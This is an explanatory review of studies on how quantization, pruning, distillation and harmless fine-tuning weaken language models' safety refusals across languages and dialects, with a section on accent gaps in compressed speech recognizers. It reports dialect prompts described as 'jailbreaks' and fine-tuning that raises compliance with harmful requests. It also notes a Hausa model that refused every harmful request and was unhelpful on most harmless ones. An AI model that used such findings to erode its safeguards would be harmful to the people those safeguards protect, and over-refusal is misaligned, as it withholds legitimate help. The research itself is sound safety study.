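The study tested general helpfulness only in English, so it doesn't show how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests in Korean and Arabic. In English, Llama's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 66.8% to 74.4%, so the repaired model wasn't simply refusing everything.

Protecting fewer weights might be more useful. Keeping 20% of Llama's weights at 16 bits gives an average of 6.4 bits per weight. That version was still safer than the original on two English sets of harmful requests, though its SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Al Hakim and colleagues tested the settings with fewer protected weights only in English.

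Developers can also use the quantization step to restore safety that a model lost earlier. *Q-realign* (2026) reports doing this for a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights in under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Such a method deliberately changes the model's behavior, and the results for critical weight protection may also be better understood as the effect of a deliberate change.

### Mixed results in English

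English-only studies have produced mixed results on whether quantization weakens refusal. Al Hakim and colleagues cite studies in which moderate quantization made models more resistant to some attacks and other studies in which it made them less safe.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. It compares 51 combinations of model and format in English, using six models with at most about 7 billion weights. In seven of eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of its original value or improved. Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. Quantization can therefore greatly reduce refusal in English too, by far more than it did in Korean and Arabic.

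When the same models were k-quantized to 5 bits or more, their refusal rates changed by less than 3 points, and the common 4-bit version did about as well by the main judge's labels. This may be partly because these files are less compressed than their names suggest. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports 4.9 and 5.2 bits per weight for the "4-bit" files of two newer models. But the extra bit is unlikely to explain a 60-point difference. Kadadekar also found that Llama 3.2 1B's quality score rose by 8 points after AWQ or GPTQ compression, which suggests that something besides rounding changed, perhaps the software that ran the models.

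Quantization seems to weaken refusals less in larger models. Ferrara found no refusal loss of 3 points or more in Qwen3.6-27B at 5.2 or 2.8 bits per weight. Gemma-4-31B lost 5.7 points at 2.2 bits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's own account of its model, gives refusal rates for harmful requests of 88.9% at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits. But these are combined rates, which could hide a loss in one language.

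Other safety behavior can weaken even when refusal stays stable. Ferrara also asked the models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, they usually challenged the stereotype or declined to continue. At 2.8 bits and below, the share of answers that did either fell by 25 to 54 percentage points. Many answers from the most compressed Qwen models only repeated the opening, and Ferrara counted these separately because a judge can mistake repetition for agreement.

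Garbled answers can make a loss of safety look larger in English as well. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 56.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits and 77.6% at 4 bits, according to a model judge. But 42% of the 4-bit answers were incoherent by a simple check for repeated phrases. Since only 58% were coherent, at least 19.6% of all 4-bit answers must have been incoherent but still counted as fulfilling the request. Such answers could account for nearly all of the 20.9-point rise.

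The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent. It fulfilled 14.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 11.0% after 4-bit quantization with AWQ, and 19.0% with another 4-bit method. With 300 requests, either change could be due to chance. The second 4-bit method had a larger effect on requests to deceive people, raising compliance from 42.7% to 53.7%.

### What a test in low-resource languages would need

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to measure refusal before and after quantization in low-resource languages and also check comprehension. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) covers only quality. It suggests that quantization may reduce quality more in Bangla than in English, but acknowledges that a fair test would have to keep the method fixed and change only the language.

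A 2026 proposal on the funding site Manifund, *quantization and the multilingual safety gap*, describes an experiment missing from existing research. An undergraduate in Mumbai plans to compare 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in ten languages, using MultiJail to test refusal and Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, to test comprehension. If refusal rates fell much further than reading scores in a low-resource language, a general loss of ability would be less likely to explain the drop in refusals. The proposal has no results yet.

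The choice of model and language will matter a lot. In tests by Anyanwu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B never refused a harmful request in Yoruba, so compression would have had no refusals to remove. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports the opposite problem in Hausa, where a model "refused" every harmful request. A judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the request at all. It was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. Swahili, one of MultiJail's languages, is a better candidate because Aziz and colleagues measured a 38.6% refusal rate there for Llama-3.1-8B, which is high enough for a drop to show.

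Belebele tests only reading. A compressed model might still understand a request in Swahili but be unable to write a sensible answer, so the experiment would also need a separate label for garbled answers. Another approach is to separate the causes statistically. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 1.9 million MultiJail answers to fit a model that estimates a language's general difficulty separately from the safety gap on particular requests. They studied commercial models, and 22 of their 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Fitting the same kind of model to answers from full-precision and quantized versions could help show which part of a loss is specific to safety.

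MultiJail is also rather small for this purpose. With one answer per request and refusal rates of about 40% in Swahili and 90% in English, the standard error of the added loss would be between 4 and 5 percentage points if the answers were independent, so the experiment could easily miss an added loss as large as Qwen's in Korean. The requested budget is at least $500 for the core experiment and $1,200 to include more repeats.

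## Dialects and accents, in full-size and compressed models

Models do worse when people write or speak in a dialect, even though a dialect shares most of its words and grammar with the standard variety that models are mainly trained on. Most of the evidence concerns this gap in uncompressed models. The few studies of compressed models mostly deal with speech recognition, where an accent can affect every word the model transcribes.

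### Reasoning questions in African American English

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions from public benchmarks of programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that they kept the essential information. Thirteen models, the newest from late 2024, then answered both versions. Their average pass rate fell from 59.7% on the original questions to 52.9% on the rewrites, a relative loss of about 11%.

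Scores in programming, mathematics and logic each fell 6 or 7 points. The score on planning questions, which ask how long a set of steps takes when some can run in parallel, fell 9 points from a much lower start of 30.2%.

GPT-4o had one of the largest losses, 11.6 points, and about four fifths of it came from planning, where its pass rate fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt also told it to think step by step, its planning pass rate fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%, and the overall loss shrank to 4.3 points. So GPT-4o could understand most of these questions, but the dialect seems to have changed how it approached them. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 2.6 points. But the step-by-step instruction widened GPT-4's loss from 6.7 to 11.5 points, so it isn't a general remedy. Asking models to rephrase the question in standard English first didn't close the gap either,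 and it made the answers longer and so more expensive.

These averages probably overstate the effect of dialect alone. The benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the original questions in training, and any rewording would remove that advantage. Lin and colleagues also describe some of the comparisons in the dialect questions as ambiguous, and ambiguity makes a question harder in any variety.

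### Human-written and rule-generated dialect

Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the drop. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard questions until they were as hard for models to predict as the dialect ones, and the larger models still scored lower on the dialect. They also ran the standard questions through a program that applies documented grammatical features of African American English. Scores fell as the program added more features, but even the heaviest alterations lowered scores less than the human rewrites did. The human writers had changed whole phrases as well as grammar, for example using "wrap it up" where the original asked the model to encode the answer.

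A study that generates dialect by rule may therefore miss some of what makes real dialect hard for a model. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, used human writers throughout. People from six regions of Vietnam rewrote 400 test items each way, which gave 2,400 dialect versions, and ten models answered them. The items covered reading comprehension, multiple-choice questions, logical inference and recognizing emotions. The average score fell by 2.82 points from about 62, a much smaller loss than in African American English, but the regions differed widely:

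| Region | Perplexity relative to standard | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | +0.4 |
| South | 1.49 | −1.8 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | −2.2 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.90 | −2.4 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | −4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | −6.2 |

The middle column shows how much worse a small language model was at predicting the dialect version than the standard one. The regions rank in almost the same order on this measure as they do by loss. Standard written Vietnamese is closest to the northern variety, and the last four rows are all central dialects, so distance from the standard seems to predict the losses well. But six regions are too few to separate the effect of distance from the effect of how much text is available in each dialect.

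Reading comprehension scores fell most, by an average of 5.2 points. In that test the question was in dialect but the passage was in standard Vietnamese, so the model had to match the two. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 38.9% to 17.1% on questions in dialect from the region between Quang Binh and Hue. GPT-4o lost only about 1 point on average across all tasks and regions. Two models adapted to Vietnamese or to Southeast Asian languages lost 1.5 and 2.5 points, which is not clearly better than general models of similar size. The one that lost less, Vistral-7B, scored just 19% on inference in standard Vietnamese, so its score on that task could not fall much further.

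Tran and colleagues chose items with many dialect-sensitive words, which should make the losses larger than in everyday use. Reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites failed to preserve the meaning and another 21.4% preserved it only partly. The average loss is below 3 points, so these changes in meaning could account for a good share of it, but they are less likely to explain why the losses follow the perplexities so closely.

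*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested email assistants with rule-generated dialect. The main model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had to answer questions about an email archive and carry out office tasks by calling software tools. The table shows its success rate with the original wording and the change in points with other wordings. ToolTalk and WorkBench are the two tool-use benchmarks.

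| Wording | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Indirect request | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal request | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |

All four varieties reduced accuracy on email questions by a similar amount. The search step still found the right email almost as often (0.9 points less on average), so most of the loss occurred when the model read the email and answered. The effect on tool use varied much more between varieties. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, so the largest dialect loss amounts to about seven of them, and the researchers didn't correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons.

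The last two rows show that hinting at a request instead of making it directly, in otherwise standard English, lowered success more on both tool-use benchmarks than any of the dialects did, and a formal request lowered it more than most of them did. Rewording alone isn't the cause, because plain, direct rewrites changed success by less than 3 points. The model may be sensitive to any departure from the usual phrasing of test questions, including dialect.

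It's unclear whether human-written versions of these dialects would have done more damage. The comparison in African American English suggests they would have. But Chen and colleagues set their program to apply dialect features at full density, which is probably higher than in most people's writing, and they call the results stress tests rather than samples of real speech.

### Refusals, dialect and stated identity

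Dialect could also affect whether a model refuses. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared prompts that state the user's identity with prompts that signal it only through dialect. They took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles on race, gender, religion and politics, and asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to respond to each in one sentence. Some prompts began by stating the user's identity, for example that he was a Black man and a sales executive. Others gave the instruction in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. A control prompt used standard English and stated no identity.

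Qwen never refused, but Gemma failed to complete the sentence for about 29% of the openings when the user said he was Black, compared with 5% in African American English and 1% in Singlish. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that gets around safety filters triggered by explicit words about identity.

The plain English control prompt weakens that conclusion. With it, Gemma failed to respond properly to 4% of the openings, slightly fewer than in African American English. African American English therefore had fewer failures only in comparison with stated identity, and Singlish was the only dialect with fewer than the control. Of the 1,743 failures in all, 38 were outright refusals and the rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. The openings weren't harmful requests, and the model may have responded this way because it treated the fragment as part of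 a longer prompt.

The researchers also used a single instruction for each dialect, repeated it for every opening, and kept the openings in standard English. They drafted the instructions with the help of a language model, and the African American English one contains the scrambled phrase "hit with a me". A different sentence in the same dialect might have given a different rate.

Singlish also scored best on quality, which the study measured as similarity to the original Wikipedia text, but the groups differed by only about 0.01 at most on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Responses to both dialects described people slightly more negatively than responses to users who stated their identity. These results are good evidence that a stated identity can change how Gemma responds, but weak evidence about safety for people who write in a dialect.

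*What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) found that, in Chinese varieties, dialect wording alone rarely made a model comply with harmful requests, and that other aspects of a prompt's form mattered far more.

### Dialect text in compressed models

*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta et al., 2024) measured how well compressed versions of Llama-2 predict standard and African American English. It covered four pruning methods, which removed 10% to 60% of the weights, and three quantization methods, at 8 or 4 bits. It compared tweets in African American English with tweets in English associated with White users in one test, and literature in African American English with a general collection of books in the other.

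The full 13-billion-weight model predicted standard English better than African American English in both tests. Compression raised perplexity on both varieties and didn't narrow the gap between them. Even with half its weights removed, the model predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English. Xu and colleagues conclude that a speaker of standard English could get better service from a model half the size, and so at perhaps half the price.

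That comparison shows that the starting gap between the dialect and standard English is larger than the damage from removing half the weights. It doesn't show that compression hurts the dialect more. If perplexity rose from 10 to 15 on standard English and from 20 to 25 on the dialect (invented numbers), the gap would stay the same, but the relative rise would be twice as large on standard English. Subject matter and spelling could also account for part of the gap, because the tweets and books in the two varieties are different texts, unlike the matched questions used to test reasoning.

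In other tests of the same models, quantization changed quality and bias scores much less than pruning did. The dialect tests measured only perplexity, which the studies of calibration text found to be a poor guide to how well a compressed model performs tasks. None of these tests measured whether compression weakens refusal more in African American English than in standard English.

### From written dialect to speech

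Spoken dialects differ from the standard language in pronunciation as well as in words and grammar. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models translate 20 Japanese dialects into English, from text and from recordings. It divided each model's score on a dialect by the model's score on the same sentences in standard Japanese, so a ratio of 1 means the dialect made no difference.

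With BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences match a reference translation, the ratio was between 0.73 and 0.86 for text and between 0.64 and 0.78 for speech. With a measure that tracks meaning more closely, it was higher, at 0.90 to 0.96 for text and 0.88 to 0.93 for speech. The dialects that a model handled well in text were mostly the ones it handled well in speech, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.91. A developer could therefore use a cheap text test to guess which dialects a speech model will handle poorly.

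The extra loss in speech is less certain. People recorded the dialect sentences, but a speech synthesizer produced the standard ones because no recordings of them existed. A clean synthetic voice is probably easier to process than a volunteer's recording, which would lower the speech ratio even if the dialect made no difference.

### Pruned speech recognizers

Pruning a speech recognizer can hurt one group of English speakers far more than others. Ginjala and colleagues used the Wanda method to remove half the weights of Whisper's largest version, large-v3. They calibrated the pruning on 128 clips of read English, then tested the pruned model on Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,000 voice-assistant commands that 593 people read aloud.

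The word error rate rose by 7.89 points for Black speakers, who already had the highest rate (9.78%), and by 0.43 points for Asian speakers, who had the lowest (3.27%). Apart from Black speakers, no group's rate rose by more than 1.5 points, and the rate for White speakers hardly changed. Relative to their starting rates, errors rose by about 80% for Black speakers and about 13% for Asian speakers. Black speakers therefore lost more in both absolute and relative terms, whereas the result of the comparison between Canadian and African accents depended on the measure used.

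Missing words made up 61% of the increase for Black speakers. Background noise doesn't seem to explain the disparity, which grew slightly when the researchers adjusted for it. A slower decoding method that compares several candidate transcripts reduced the increase for Black speakers to 5.63 points. The significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat clips from the same person as independent, but a difference of more than 7 points is unlikely to be due to which speakers happened to take part.

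Fair-Speech records speakers' ethnicity rather than their dialect. The speakers also all read from a script, so the test captures pronunciation but little of the grammar of African American English. Ginjala and colleagues expect a larger effect in spontaneous speech, where earlier work found wider gaps.

The result also changes with the size of the model. The next table compares the gap between Black and Asian speakers before and after half-pruning, measured in the seconds needed to correct a minute of transcribed speech at five seconds per error.

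| Whisper model | Gap before | Gap after | Increase | Relative increase | Change in worst-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 100.3 | 124.1 | 23.8 | 24% | −34% |
| small | 58.7 | 89.2 | 30.5 | 52% | −2% |
| medium | 37.5 | 70.5 | 33.1 | 88% | +35% |
| large-v3 | 30.1 | 63.7 | 33.6 | 111% | +58% |

Judged by the last two columns, pruning widens the gap much more in larger models, as Ginjala and colleagues report. Earlier research on image models found the opposite. Measured in seconds, though, the gap grows by nearly the same amount in the three larger models. The relative figures rise mainly because the larger models started with smaller gaps. In the small models, pruning made transcripts worse for everyone, which lowers the ratio. Even after pruning, the largest model had a smaller gap than the base model had before it.

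Ginjala and colleagues suspect that pruning affected Black speakers so severely because Wanda removes weights that matter for rarer kinds of speech, but their experiments can't confirm this. An obvious test would be to change the speakers in the calibration clips, because the calibration language mattered a lot in some pruned text models.

### Removing whole layers

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, pruned a newer kind of speech model. In this design, Whisper's encoder, the half that processes sound, feeds a language model that writes the transcript. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and each time retrained the small component that connects it to the language model. They also tested on Fair-Speech. These are the word error rates with the largest encoder, which has 32 layers:

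| Layers removed | All speakers | Black | Asian | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

Removing the first two layers slightly improved the average error rate but raised the rate for Black speakers by 0.9 points. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that removing the layers did no harm. However, the rise was small, and Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once. Their significance test accounts for chance in the choice of clips but not in the training, and another training run might have changed the rate by as much.

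The wider gap after removing eight layers is much harder to dismiss. Black speakers lost 23.8 points and Asian speakers 12.8, but the ratio of their errors barely changed because errors roughly doubled in both groups. In whisper-large-v3, the gap and the ratio both grew. Half-pruning that model left most groups almost unharmed, while removing eight layers raised every group's errors by more than half. Black speakers end up with the most additional errors in both experiments, but the results differ on whether pruning multiplies their errors more than other people's.

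Problems were easier to see with the smaller encoders because the average error rate itself rose. Removing two layers raised it by 10.8 points with the smallest encoder and by 2.3 points with the middle one.

Kolluri and colleagues report that accent gaps in Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, persisted after pruning but did not clearly widen. After eight layers were pruned, the ratio of error rates for Indian and South Asian accents to those for American accents went from 1.42 to 1.39. The absolute gap still grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, and a speaker with an Indian accent would notice those extra errors when correcting a transcript. The pattern was similar in Dutch for Belgian speakers compared with speakers from the Netherlands. The Danish results were too poor and too sparse to compare groups.

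### Rounding and runaway transcripts

*Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (Palmeira Ferraz, 2023) compared Whisper's transcripts sentence by sentence before and after 8-bit quantization, which stores the model's weights in 8 bits. The pattern of changes was the same for men and women and for all age groups, so quantization changed the differences between these groups little. There were too few recordings to report on accents. The effect did vary by language. In languages with under 10 hours of transcribed training speech, the error rate changed by more than 5 points in about a quarter of sentences, while in those with at least 5,000 hours almost no sentences changed that much.

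Ginjala and colleagues provide the missing evidence on accents, at least for English. When models were compressed to 8 bits, only 7 of 427 changes in a group's error rate were statistically significant, and most of those were in small samples. The result was much the same for an IBM speech model with a different design, whose worst-to-best ratio rose from 2.88 to 2.90.

When whisper-tiny, the smallest model, was compressed to 4 bits with the HQQ method, its error rate on Common Voice rose for all seven accents, by 5.5 points for Canadian speakers and 13.2 points for African speakers. It also produced more runaway transcripts, which Ginjala and colleagues defined as transcripts that contained more than five repetitions of five-word sequences or were over three times the correct length.

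The test used recordings of English in dozens of African accents. Runaway transcripts became five to seven times as common for three groups, rising from 3 to 20 of 66 clips for Kanuri speakers, from 3 to 18 of 196 for Hausa speakers and from 8 to 41 of 648 for Yoruba speakers. A single runaway transcript can take minutes to repair, so the average word error rate understates the harm.

Most of this increase was shared by African accents in general. Across all of them, the share of runaway transcripts almost quadrupled, from 1.5% to 5.8%. The Yoruba increase of 5.1 times was only moderately larger than this overall increase, and the Igbo and Swahili increases were smaller. The three accents also stand out partly because the researchers picked them from 62 for their large increases, and repeating the test would probably give smaller increases. Kanuri is the clearest exception, since nearly a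 third of its clips went wrong, although 66 clips is a small sample.

The rounding method also mattered. HQQ significantly increased runaway transcripts for seven of the 62 accents, while NF4, another 4-bit method, did so for only one. In whisper-large-v3, HQQ caused no significant increase for any accent. The danger is therefore greatest in the tiny models that run on phones and other small devices, where people also most need 4-bit storage.

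### Distillation

Distillation gave the most encouraging results for equality between groups. Distil-Whisper is a family of smaller models trained on transcripts produced by the full Whisper models. Ginjala and colleagues compared three of them with their full-size counterparts, at several levels of precision and on three sets of recordings. The smaller model had a lower worst-to-best ratio in 21 of 27 comparisons. The ratio barely changed in two others and was higher in the remaining four, all of which tested distil-medium.en on Fair-Speech.

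The average error rate rose in all 27 comparisons, by 0.07% to 31% in relative terms. Where the ratio fell, errors grew by a smaller proportion in the worst-served group than in the best-served one, so a lower ratio doesn't mean that anybody got better transcripts. For example, if one group's error rate rose from 4% to 6% and another's from 10% to 13% (invented numbers), the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 2.2 while the gap grew from 6 to 7 percentage points. The 27 comparisons also overlap heavily, because they involve only three pairs of models. Distillation looks safer than half-pruning for the groups that Whisper serves worst, but nobody should expect it to improve their transcripts.

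Further training doesn't necessarily favor those groups either. When Kolluri and colleagues added LoRA fine-tuning, errors fell for every group, but the error ratio between Black and Asian speakers rose from 1.99 to 2.20 before any pruning. With ten layers removed, LoRA reduced errors by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 for Black speakers. The training recordings came from Common Voice and weren't chosen to help any particular group. In the Japanese experiments, Mizumoto and colleagues did train on dialect recordings, and their models became more robust to dialect.

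## Fine-tuning and safety across languages

Fine-tuning a model to change some of its behavior can also weaken refusals that developers did not intend to change.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusal

Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes a layer's original weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀. The rank r is the width of B, and α/r scales the product. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many, and training changes only these. Training can still weaken the model's refusal behavior while W₀ is frozen, because the layer computes with the sum of W₀ and the scaled product.

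Harmless fine-tuning examples nearly always show a model answering, so they don't correct damage to its refusals. The size of the damage is still puzzling, because earlier work found that refusal depends heavily on a small part of a model's weights, and training on math problems, for example, should not affect most of those weights.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, they approximate the damage to a behavior as

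½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where the matrix F measures how strongly the model's answers react to a change in each direction. The reaction is strong in only a few directions. Training may start out at right angles to these, but its path can curve toward them. Under the theory's assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time, and damage grows with the square of that movement. Doubling the time early in training would therefore multiply the damage by about 16.

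Their experiments, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, support only part of this. A few directions did dominate F. After full fine-tuning, the overlap between those directions and the weight changes separated most of the damaging datasets from the benign ones, but it worked much less well for LoRA. The fourth-power law is untested because measuring the curvature itself required too much computation. The theory also predicts only that a model will depart from its original answers, not whether it will refuse less or more.

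Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that safety doesn't have directions of its own. In five Llama and Qwen models, the directions that strengthened safe behavior also strengthened useful behavior. If that holds generally, developers can't improve usefulness while avoiding the directions that affect safety. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety more when the data resembles the model's original safety-training data.

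### A thousand harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues ran the broadest multilingual test. They generated 1,000 harmless English requests with answers, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, using LoRA. They trained each model on every combination of nine languages, three random seeds and two training lengths, which gave 324 fine-tuned models. The study covers 357 models in total, including the six originals and 27 versions trained at a gentler setting.

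Each model responded to 440 harmful requests from a test called SORRY-Bench, in English and in the language of its training examples. Native speakers had reviewed every translation and rewritten the bad ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model fulfilled (its compliance rate) before and after one pass through the training examples.

| Tuned in / tested in | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
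|---|---|---|---|
| English / English | 30.2 → 65.5 | 34.5 → 38.4 | 83.2 → 69.8 |
| Portuguese / English | 30.2 → 72.0 | 34.5 → 49.5 | 83.2 → 72.5 |
| Portuguese / Portuguese | 17.7 → 60.3 | 13.2 → 25.8 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Hindi / English | 30.2 → 76.8 | 34.5 → 50.5 | 83.2 → 36.5 |
| Hindi / Hindi | 16.6 → 42.0 | 23.0 → 13.7 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Gemma-3-1B became much more compliant in every row. Training on Hindi examples weakened its English refusals more than training on English examples did. The Hindi training also raised compliance by more percentage points in English (46.6) than in Hindi (25.4), although both rates rose about 2.5-fold.

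At the gentler setting, where α/r was 2 instead of 8, the order reversed, and Gemma's compliance rose more in the tuning language than in English. After Portuguese tuning, it rose by 24.8 points in Portuguese but only 6.6 in English. After Hindi tuning, it rose by 26.7 points in Hindi and 14.6 in English. A developer who used this setting to tune in Portuguese and tested only in English would have missed most of the loss of safety.

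Hawkins and colleagues conclude that tuning in other languages amplifies the effect of tuning in English. In two thirds of cases, the ratio of compliance after tuning to compliance before was higher for a model tuned and tested in another language than for one tuned and tested in English. But compliance usually started lower outside English, which tends to inflate the ratios. When Gemma was tuned and tested in the same language, its compliance grew by a factor of 2.5 in Hindi and 2.2 in English, but the rise in Hindi was 10 points smaller.

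The larger models changed less and in different ways. English tuning hardly affected Gemma-3-4B's English refusals, and tuning in other languages generally made it comply with fewer harmful requests in English. But after Portuguese tuning, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whatever the tuning language, but its compliance in the tuning language rose for only about half of the languages.

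The main tests measure refusals only in English and the tuning language. They omit the common situation where a model is used in some other language, so they don't measure how Portuguese tuning affects refusals in Hindi, or how English tuning affects refusals in any other language.

### Falling compliance and damaged models

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests in every language except Chinese, but it also answered fewer harmless ones. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was breaking down, so the drop in compliance may not mean that it became safer. Its 4.8% compliance rate in Hindi may mean that it had nearly stopped giving usable Hindi answers.

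Results from longer training support that suspicion. Three passes through the examples had little effect on English compliance but lowered compliance in the tuning language in some models. After five passes, compliance often fell to zero, which the researchers attribute to a collapse of the models' abilities.

General ability doesn't explain the rest of the results. Gemma-3-1B's compliance with harmful requests roughly doubled, while it answered about as many harmless ones as before. The knowledge score predicted changes in compliance poorly. It came from a much-shortened exam, so chance could hide a weak link between the two, but a strong link that held for every model would probably have shown up.

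Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far tuning moved the direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured this at a layer about 80% of the way through the model. To find the direction, they averaged the model's activity over 44 harmful requests and subtracted its average over 44 harmless ones. Other researchers use similar directions to calculate harmfulness scores.

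English tuning produced the largest movement in five of the six models, but often the smallest change in compliance. In both Llama models, compliance increased most when the movement was smallest. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B refused more when the movement was small, and complied about as often as they originally had when it was larger. The two smallest models showed no consistent pattern.

The distance a model moves is therefore a poor warning sign. It is less clear why English tuning moves a model so far and does so little harm. The analysis used a single set of prompts, apparently in English, and tuning on English examples may change how a model processes English text more than tuning on other languages does. Each model also contributed only nine data points, one per tuning language, which is few for estimating a relationship.

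### Bad translations, small models and fast training

Poor data can make the results hard to interpret, as with Irish. Native speakers checked a tenth of the translated training examples and found 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Only 59% of the Tagalog examples were fully accurate, though most of the rest had only minor errors. Hawkins and colleagues also translated the models' answers back into English before scoring them. Of the translated answers they checked, 74% were accurate for Irish and Tagalog, compared with at least 91% for the other languages.

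Irish was the only tuning language that didn't sharply raise Gemma-3-1B's compliance. It also has the least data of the nine, so the study can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of bad translations. The same problem applies to the finding that, in two of the smallest models, compliance in the tuning language rose more when that language had more data.

The models' small size is another limit. In a check with gentle tuning in English and Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant in English, with a larger increase after English tuning than after Hindi tuning. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights became less compliant. The differences between families therefore extend to somewhat larger models, but this is weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions of weights.

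The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also high in the main setting. Hawkins and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ and multiplied the correction by 8, for an effective rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose consistently at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and suggests a lower rate as a simple remedy. But lower rates don't always help. *DataRx* (2026) found substantial damage at 2 × 10⁻⁵ in a Mistral model that had weak safety training to begin with. It also found that models tuned at the higher of its two rates usually did better at the new task, so developers have a reason to use higher rates.

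Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, used far lower learning rates, from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶, but trained on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions per language. They tuned separate models in Korean, Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. They also tuned each original model on 2,000 English safety examples. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to MultiJail's harmful requests.

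| Model and test language | Before | After ordinary tuning in that language | After English safety tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 37.8 | 57.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | 42.8 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Telugu | 47.4 | 49.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 55.9 | 58.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 10.7 | 44.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bengali | 32.0 | 36.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Telugu | 50.0 | 52.8 | 51.2 |
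| Qwen3-8B, Swahili | 72.9 | 73.4 | 75.8 |

Ordinary tuning raised the share of unsafe answers in every row, but by far the most in Korean, where both models had started safest. For Llama, the learning rate could explain this, because it was ten times as high for Korean as for Swahili. Qwen's learning rate was the same for Korean, Bengali and Telugu, yet its share of unsafe answers rose by 34 points in Korean, 5 in Bengali and 3 in Telugu. That rate was very low, but it still didn't preserve Qwen's refusals in Korean. The language itself may not be the cause, because the instruction datasets also differed between languages.

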